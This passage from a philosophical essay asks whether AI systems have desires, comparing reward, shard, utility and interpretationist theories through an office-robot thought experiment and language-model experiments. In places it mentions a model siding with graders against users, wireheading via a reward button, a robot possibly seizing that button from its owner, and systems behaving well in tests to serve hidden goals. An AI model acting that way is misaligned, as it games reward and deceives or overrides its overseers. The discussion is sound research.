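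The third reason is related to the problem Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious, that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Their first reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so one instance may want to win at chess while another wants to write a poem. On this view, a model's desires are numerous and short-lived but still real. Their second reply is that a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. This reply is easier to test, and the experiments on o3 give it some support, although a late version of the model tended to side with graders against users.

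*Position* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that failures of continuity and consistency cast doubt on whether language model agents are really agents. It recommends measuring continuity and consistency before, during and after deployment. These measurements would also help to decide between Goldstein and Levinstein's replies.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the outcomes that models prefer in forced choices also motivate them to write better, and found that they did not. A follow-up summary, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reports that the size of the incentive made no difference either. The models' work was no better when they could save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake. Yet when a model was told that it was a "world-class" writer or translator, rather than a "skilled" one, its work won 61.2% of comparisons. The summary proposes assuming that language models have no desires unless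 there is evidence that they do, but acknowledges that the results do not prove this.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence for desires in language models. Models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating, and their ratings correlated strongly with their effort and performance. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* answers that a model which rates a task as motivating may just be predicting that it will do the task well. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only what would happen if the model won.

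Their experiment is better for that reason, but it does not justify assuming that models have no desires. It tested whether models would work harder for an unrelated good cause. A model might not care about pandas and still want to do what its user asks, much as a plumber may want to fix a leak but not care which charity gets the fee. The models also did worse work for harmful causes, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. This looks like the effect of an aversion, and it could be one even though the models probably learned in training to avoid helping with such things.

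### Can researchers find a desire by looking inside?

Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for those who identify desires with inner states, because researchers can observe everything that happens inside a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think this access is not enough. Researchers' findings also depend on what they look for. For example, probes of the Othello model gave very different results when researchers classified squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

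Their main argument is that the usual tests cannot distinguish similar mental states. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. Like a belief, this acceptance guides what she does in court and has to fit with the other things she accepts, so an inner state with these features could be either. To tell which it is, we would watch her in other situations. If she believes he is innocent, she will also rely on it outside the courtroom, and new evidence may change her mind. If she only accepts it, she may stop relying on it when something else is at stake, such as whether to let him look after her children.

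An inner state that predicts which task a model chooses might be a desire for that task, but it might also represent what the user expects or what a certain character would choose. Friedman and Duede discuss a proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who apply a holistic theory with eight typical features of desire. Several of these features, such as noticing information relevant to what one wants, are patterns of behaviour across many situations, so a probe of a few prompts could not establish them.

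Arghal and colleagues argue almost the reverse, that behavioural tests of an agent's goals need support from what researchers find inside it. The two positions are compatible, because Friedman and Duede want to combine interpretability with behavioural tests. Gilg and colleagues, for example, changed which task Gemma chose by adjusting its internal activity along one direction. Researchers could next make the same adjustment while the model writes an essay that could win money for pandas. If the essay improved, they would have much better reason to call the internal state a desire.

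### Can a model want anything after training ends?

None of these tests examines learning, which is what matters for the reward theories. Developers normally stop updating a model's weights when they release it. If a coding agent works for hours and finally represents that all its tests have passed, this representation does not change its weights. On Arpaly and Schroeder's definition, the agent therefore seems never to have wanted the tests to pass.

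Much of the arrangement that would make something drive a language model's learning was never inside the network. A separate grader scored the model's outputs and a separate program calculated the updates, and neither comes with the weights when developers release them. Arpaly and Schroeder could compare the model to Juan when he is asleep and his desire for approval is idle, but Juan still has that arrangement inside him while he sleeps.

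The model would learn again if developers resumed its training, but they could use any grader, including one that rewarded failed tests, so this possibility does not identify anything the model wants now. Tying the model's desires to future training would also have the strange implication that two identical copies, behaving in exactly the same way on the same task, would want different things if a company planned to train only one of them further.

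Pober's theory deals with this better, because a prediction of reward can outlast the learning that produced it. AlphaGo still estimates its chances of winning after training, and a language model might likewise predict a grader's approval. But a prediction stored in fixed weights stays the same however often it turns out wrong, while Homer's predicted reward falls after one disappointing Milky Way. Pober would have to allow that a network can have a reward system even when it can no longer learn from reward.

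Learning within a conversation may provide another answer. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a similar problem about belief. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that anyone who has a belief must be able to change it in response to strong evidence, which seems to rule out beliefs in a system with fixed weights. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models change their answers in response to examples and corrections in a prompt, and that humans, like models, often forget what they learn. The probability of an output is π_θ(a | s, c), where θ stands for the weights and c for the conversation so far, so it can change as the conversation continues even though the weights stay fixed.

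On a reward theory, a model would have to learn from reward, and not just from information, to have desires. The network that switched levers after a few failed pulls seems to have learned from reward with fixed weights. Reflexion is similar, since its evaluation of one attempt influences the next. On this theory, such systems might have desires that last as long as they keep a record of their successes and failures.

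However, a user could tell a capable language model to find the lever that never pays, and the model could use the same record of rewards to settle on the opposite lever. A reward theorist might say that the instruction made losing count as a reward. But the instruction also affects what the model does before it has learned anything from rewards. For example, if someone had told the model that the left lever usually pays, the instruction would affect which lever it pulled first. The state that the instruction produces guides both the first pull and the later learning, so it is a better candidate for the desire than the learning is.

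Finally, a reward theorist could accept that a model's desires end with its training. On this view, a released model that works for a grader's approval is acting on tendencies produced by desires it no longer has. This position is consistent, and the theory implies the same about the woman who keeps planning holidays after losing her capacity for reward-based learning. But people who ask what a released model wants usually need to know what it will do, and this answer would not help them.

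Butlin's account of goals avoids the problem because it depends on how a system learned. A model could keep a goal from its training after its weights stop changing, just as a heart still has the function of pumping blood in someone who will never have children. That goal may be hard to identify from the training. If developers rewarded a model for honest answers, it could have learned to be honest or to say whatever a grader would take to be honest.

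## Which theory of desire fits which reading of an AI system's goals?

The theories of desire are easier to compare when they all describe the same system. Imagine an office robot that fetches juice. When a light comes on, it rolls along a corridor to a hatch, picks up an orange carton and dips a probe into it. If the probe detects juice, a circuit inside the robot produces a reward of 1. The robot learned the job by temporal-difference learning, so it has learned to predict reward from the light and the carton. It also plans using a simple map of the building.

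The reward circuit has to be inside the robot, because the original reward theory would not apply if an engineer sent the rewards.

### Five tests

Suppose the robot goes through five tests and starts each one fully trained:

- Empty hatch: the light comes on as usual, but there is no juice. After several wasted trips, the robot stops going.
- Reward button: a button on the wall sends a reward of 1 straight to the learning program. The robot bumps into it by accident and later presses it often.
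- Learning off: engineers stop all further learning, and the robot goes on fetching juice.
- Harmful juice: a message tells the robot that today's juice will leak and wreck its motors for good. It leaves the carton where it is.
- New building: juice comes in glass bottles, and the orange cartons contain paint. The robot picks up a carton.

The table shows what the robot wants on each account. The entries are inferred from the definitions rather than taken from published work by the accounts' defenders.

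| Account | Empty hatch | Reward button | Learning off | Harmful juice | New building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based | Juice | Juice, and to press the button | Juice | Juice, but other things more | Juice if it takes the paint for juice, otherwise cartons |
| Original reward | Juice | Juice only | Nothing | Juice, as much as ever | Juice |
| Revised reward | Juice, perhaps less after each trip | Juice, and to press the button | Juice | Juice, perhaps less | Cartons, until its prediction changes |
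| Utility-theoretic | Juice | Reward, or juice and button presses | Juice | As much juice as possible in the long run | Juice with a false belief, or cartons |
| Shard-theoretic | Juice, but the light activates this less | Juice, and a new value for pressing | Juice | Juice, but other plans win | Cartons, and perhaps other things that went with juice |
| Stance-based | Juice | Whichever of these predicts best | Juice | Juice in the long run | Whichever of these predicts best |

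### Why the accounts disagree

On all six accounts, the robot wants juice when it first sets off for the empty hatch. The accounts differ on what has changed when it stops going. On the action-based and utility-theoretic accounts, only its belief about the light has changed. On the revised reward theory, its desire may have weakened too. With a learning rate of 0.5, the reward the robot predicts when the light comes on falls from 1 to 0.5 after one empty trip and to 0.125 after three. But this number combines how rewarding juice would be with how likely it is, so a fall in the number doesn't by itself show that the robot wants juice less. A farmer, for example, can want rain just as much in the third month of a drought, when she has stopped expecting any.

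Pober's definition seems to avoid the problem, because it depends on whether the robot predicts that juice will be rewarding, not on whether it predicts that there will be juice. However, Pober also identifies the desire with a standing readiness to respond to cues for juice, and the light is no longer a cue. The likely reply is that other cues remain. Pober cites the neuroscientist Roy Wise's point that the look of a reward can become a cue, as a banana's yellow skin does for someone who has eaten bananas. The robot would then still want juice as long as it responded to the sight of a carton. A shard theorist can similarly say that the wasted trips weaken the influence of the light but not that of a carton in view.

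The two reward theories differ on whether the robot wants to press the button. On the original theory it never does, because the button acts on learning directly and not through any representation. On the revised theory it does once it has learned to expect reward from pressing. But what the original theory implies depends on how the reward circuit is wired. If the circuit instead responded to the robot's seeing the button go down, a representation of the pressed button would drive learning. An observer couldn't tell this robot from the first by watching them, but on the original theory it would have wanted the button pressed before it knew there was one, just as Marge would always have wanted frog legs.

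The utility-theoretic account has a different problem, which is that more than one utility function fits the robot's behavior. A function that gives 1 to each carton of juice fitted the robot's training as well as one that gives 1 to each unit of reward. The button presses rule out the function that counts only juice, but the robot may value juice and button presses rather than reward. To test this, someone could add to the robot's map a lever that also produces reward. A robot that wants reward should pull the lever without having tried it before, while a robot that wants juice and button presses should ignore it.

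A shard theorist would expect the robot to ignore the lever, at least at first. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives one reason. If the credit for an unexpected reward goes mainly to whatever came slightly before it, the reward signal comes too late to get much of it. The robot would then learn to find the button attractive, not the signal it sends. Byrnes therefore thinks a robot controlled by a reward button might or might not try to take the button from its owner.

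When learning stops, only the original reward theory implies that the robot no longer wants juice, and even this depends on how the engineers stop the learning. They might leave the reward circuit running but prevent its signals from changing anything. Schroeder wrote in 2004 that to desire something is to be organised so that representations of it contribute to producing reward signals. By that wording, the robot still wants juice. Arpaly and Schroeder later wrote that something is a reward because it triggers learning. Juice no longer does, so by the later wording the robot doesn't want it.

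After the message about harmful juice, all the accounts still agree that the robot wants juice, but they explain its refusal differently. Suppose it normally fetches a carton a day and discounts each later day by a factor of 0.9. Taking today's carton usually has a predicted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and leaving it has a total of 9. If today's juice will wreck the motors, the total for taking it falls to 1, while the total for leaving it is still 9 if tomorrow's juice is safe. On the utility-theoretic account, the robot therefore refuses the carton because it wants juice and predicts a higher total from leaving it.

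On the original reward theory, the desire is as strong as before, because juice on the probe would still produce a reward of 1. The revised theory is less definite. Pober describes the reward system as predicting reward in the near future, which suggests that the desire for today's carton still has a strength of 1. If the strength of the desire is instead the total predicted reward for taking the carton, it has fallen from 10 to 1.

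A robot that relied on stored predictions would still compare 10 with 9 and take the carton, because the message did not cause a prediction error. The rats that approached the salt lever when they needed sodium were more flexible, and Byrnes suggests a design that could produce this flexibility. One part of the brain learns to predict what a plan will lead to, such as a large meal. A simpler part scores that outcome, adding points for food when the animal is hungry and subtracting them when it is full. With a similar design, the robot could stop wanting juice as soon as it learned that its motors were at risk.

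Shard theory suggests that the robot's location might matter too. If it got the message at its charging dock, it could plan to stay away from the hatch, but with the carton in front of it, the juice-shard would be more active and might determine what the robot does. A utility function that counts only cartons gives no reason to expect this difference.

In the new building, the original reward theory implies that the robot wants juice and has gone to the wrong container, since its probe would respond to the bottles but not to the paint. The revised theory implies that it wants a carton, because it learned in training to predict reward from cartons. After a few failures the prediction would fall, as Homer's did for Milky Ways. Under the action-based theory, the answer depends on whether the robot believes the paint is juice. Shard theory allows several answers at once, because training could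 have produced separate shards for orange objects and for the far ends of corridors.

An experiment with a language model produced a similar conflict. Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing on some of the grids that GPT-OSS-20B had to cross to reach its goal. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. On grids with two equally short routes, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

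The researchers suggest that the instruction was competing with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. A small fixed utility for keys does not explain the results very well. Unless the model's choices were very noisy, such a utility should have led it to take the route with the key nearly every time that route had no disadvantage. A contextual influence fits better, though it may have come from text about games rather than from reinforcement.

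### Shards and the reward theories

Part of the comparison between shards and desires has already been published, because Byrnes treats desires as predicted rewards that a learning process keeps editing. The comparisons with the two philosophical reward theories are inferences from those theories' definitions, since Arpaly and Schroeder wrote before shard theory existed and Pober does not discuss it.

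Reinforcement is central to both shard theory and the original reward theory, which makes them seem a natural match. However, the reward theory identifies desire with what drives learning, while shard theory identifies a value with what learning has produced. The strongest objection to the match is that either state can exist without the other. Before its first day of training, the robot already has a probe that triggers its reward circuit, so on the reward theory it wants juice, although it has no tendency to fetch any. It has no juice-shard until it has learned something. When learning stops, the juice-shard remains, but the desire, on Arpaly and Schroeder's definition, does not.

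The theories would agree more closely if learned values could produce reward signals. Pope and Turner describe the brain's reward circuitry as simple and inherited, but Byrnes argues that some reward signals depend partly on learning. Suppose someone who is short of salt thinks of eating a salty cracker. A learned part of her brain predicts that eating it will provide salt, and an inherited part, which registers what her body needs, responds by rewarding the thought. If a juice-shard could affect learning in this way, it would help to constitute juice as a reward, and both theories would imply the same desire. The office robot can't do this, because only its probe and the button can produce reward.

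The revised reward theory matches shard theory better. Predicted rewards and shards are both learned, can both respond to a cue before the outcome arrives, and can both be out of date. Byrnes's desires, like shard theory's values, include ones that the person rejects, such as the desire for another cigarette. Byrnes prefers the word "desire" to "goal" or "utility" partly because the other two suggest that an agent's aims are consistent. The process that edits the desires does not understand them, so the same plan can seem attractive or unattractive depending on how the agent thinks about it.

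The main problem with this match is that a shard need not involve any prediction. REINFORCE can train a network without teaching it to estimate future reward. If engineers used REINFORCE to train a second robot that behaved just like the first, the second robot could have the same juice-shard. But on the revised theory, it would want juice only if something inside it predicted that juice would be rewarding.

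### Shards, learning history and action

Dretske's 1988 account has a similar structure to shard theory, though he did not make the comparison himself. The office robot goes to the hatch in response to the light, much as Dretske's rat presses the bar in response to the tone. A simple shard could form in the same way.

On both accounts, past rewards explain what controls the robot now, but the match is only with Dretske's explanation of behaviour. Dretske called the state that learning recruits a belief. For him, the robot's desire for juice is whatever makes juice reinforce its behaviour, which is closer to what Arpaly and Schroeder identify as the desire.

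Both accounts also need a reason why an agent's history should matter. Dennett asked why Dretske required learning, since evolution or a designer could connect the same inner state to the same behaviour. Butlin replies that without this requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Shard theorists have less reason to require learning, because if engineers wrote the robot's tendencies by hand, they would still influence its decisions just as shards do.

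Butlin also uses history to provide a standard of success. If the robot learned to fetch cartons because they contained juice, it makes a mistake when it fetches paint. Shard theory has no equivalent standard, so nothing in it makes fetching paint an error. A shard that bids for orange cartons is active in the new building for the same reason as before.

Shard theory also resembles the action-based theory, since we identify a shard by how it influences decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers typically count one desire as stronger than another if, other things being equal, a person who believes she can satisfy only one of them is disposed to act on the first. A shard that usually prevails over others in decisions would be strong in this sense. The baby's reflex to grab a pouch belongs to a shard, but it does not depend on any belief about what will bring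 juice, so it is not a desire on the refined action-based theory. Only shards that work through planning clearly fit both theories.

Radioman's urge may also be a shard, since it influences what he does in a particular context, whether or not he endorses it. Quinn does not say whether reinforcement produced the urge. If a brain injury produced it, it would not be a shard by the usual definition, though Radioman would behave the same way. Pober mentions a modified Radioman whose reward system produces the right kind of signal when he turns on a radio, but who has no other typical feature of desire. The original reward theory seems to imply that the modified Radioman wants radios to be on, and repeated rewards would probably give him a radio-shard too.

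The modified Radioman still sees nothing good in turning on radios, which was Quinn's point. So finding a shard in an AI system would show that something influences its decisions, but not that the system finds anything appealing or has any reason to act. Calling the influence a "value" can hide this difference. Lewis explained valuing in terms of second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. On such a view, a smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes does not value them, however strong her cigarette-shard is.

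*Desire homuncularism*, an undated abstract for a talk, proposes something closer to a society of shards, though it does not mention shard theory. It argues that complex desires about the world must be built from simpler ones. A company can replace an employee and keep pursuing profit, but a volunteer club's aims change as members join and leave. The club is also harder to deceive, because someone would have to satisfy or deceive each member separately, whereas changing numbers in a spreadsheet could make a company appear to reach its goal.

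An agent with many shards resembles the club. If the office robot had separate shards for juice, company and clean floors, a reward button would provide none of the things they bid for. The robot might therefore not choose to press the button, but it could still press it by accident, which could reinforce a new shard for pressing. The comparison is limited because the talk's argument requires parts that themselves care about something, and Pope and Turner deny that simple shards are agents.

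### Utility functions and belief-desire psychology

The utility-theoretic reading matches belief-desire psychology with an added requirement of coherence. Philosophers have connected the two for decades. Davidson, for example, used decision theory to work out people's beliefs and desires. Both explain the robot's trip to the hatch by what it wants and what it believes it will find there. But belief-desire psychology allows the robot to want juice and clean floors without a settled way to compare them, whereas a utility function specifies how much of one it would give up for the other and rules out circular preferences.

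This coherence probably has little to do with wanting. Many people make both of the choices in Allais's example, which no utility function fits, and they still want money. The program that stored a separate answer for every pair of drinks has a utility function, but it has no desires if desires are causes. Byrnes avoids the term "utility function" partly because it suggests an agent that merely behaves as if it had certain desires.

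A defender of the match can treat a utility function as a description of what an agent would want if it made its desires consistent. This works well for the office robot, which wants very little, but less well for an agent with many conflicting desires, because there may be several ways to make them consistent, as there were for the person brought up to keep promises.

### The intentional stance and interpretationism

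The stance-based reading applies interpretationism, a connection Dennett himself made in his work on chess programs. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models. They consider the idea that models are like photocopiers, which only pass on what people have written. This idea can explain how even new text inherits its meaning from human writing, but it does not easily explain cases where a model seems to refer to something new. An interpretationist can answer that a model has beliefs, desires and intentions if they explain its behaviour well, and that it can then use words to refer to things as people do.

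Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and that it does not require consciousness or intelligence. On this view, the office robot has beliefs and desires, and perhaps a thermostat does too. This matters more to someone who wants to know whether a system cares about anything than to someone who only wants to predict what it will do.

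Dennett's later work provides a stronger objection. According to *Desire homuncularism*, Dennett suggested in 2017 that a genuine mind must be built from parts with simpler forms of caring and agency. If so, we could predict two systems equally well from the intentional stance even though only one had a mind, so being predictable in this way would not be enough for a system to have desires.

The stance-based and action-based verdicts on the robot are very similar because both depend on how the agent is disposed to act, as they did for Isabella. The new building is a hard case for both because the robot may want juice and mistake the paint for juice, or it may want cartons. An interpretationist chooses whichever pair of belief and desire works better overall. An action-based theorist might hope to work out what the robot believes first, but, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, many dispositionalists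 define belief partly by how it combines with desire.

### Choices, training records and circuits

The utility-theoretic and stance-based readings give researchers reason to study a system's choices. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that choices can in principle reveal an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must observe its surroundings fully, choose optimally and do equally well in new environments, and the experimenter must be able to design those environments. Language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. A system might also behave well in a test because doing so serves some other goal.

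A researcher could at least add the lever to the office robot's map and see whether the robot went there. She would have to check separately that it could pull levers, because a robot that never pulls one may be unable to. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* similarly checks the abilities of language models separately.

Shard theory and Dretske's account both give researchers a reason to study a system's training. An overview on LessWrong describes shard theory as an attempt to find systematic relationships between the rewards an agent has received and the values it learns. The robot's training records would show that every successful trip ended at the far end of a corridor, at an orange carton with juice inside. The robot could have learned to want the orange carton, the end of the corridor or the juice. A researcher can't tell which from the records alone, but can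 use them to choose a new building where the three are in different places.

Under the original reward theory, the researcher should find out what drives the robot's learning. If she tested different liquids on the probe, she would soon find that juice triggers the reward circuit. On this theory, the robot therefore wants juice. She would also need to know what the robot had learned to predict that it will pick up paint on its next trip.

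The revised reward theory is a reason to look inside the robot for whatever predicts reward before the probe touches the carton. Realists about shards or utilities should look for causes inside it too. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map from their language model's internal activity and worked out the best moves on it. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map. In many of these cases, the model was probably still pursuing the goal but working from an inaccurate map. A similar method might show whether the robot mistakes the paint for juice.

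The results of such a probe depend on when researchers use it. The recovered map was about 75% accurate before the model reasoned about its move and 60% accurate afterwards. Over the same period, another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Researchers who looked only after the reasoning would learn more about the model's next move and less about its representation of the goal's location.

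Researchers also found it harder to change the model's behaviour than to read its map. Replacing its internal activity affected its moves only when done in every layer at once and at certain points in the text. The map is therefore better evidence of what the model represents than of what causes its moves.

Friedman and Duede note that we attribute mental states to people partly to find ways to influence them, and that some researchers hope to do the same with language models. For the office robot, the most useful theory depends on what someone plans to change. Engineers who plan to keep training it need to know what triggers its reward circuit, because that will shape what it learns next. An office manager who wants to keep it away from the paint tomorrow needs to know what attracts it now.
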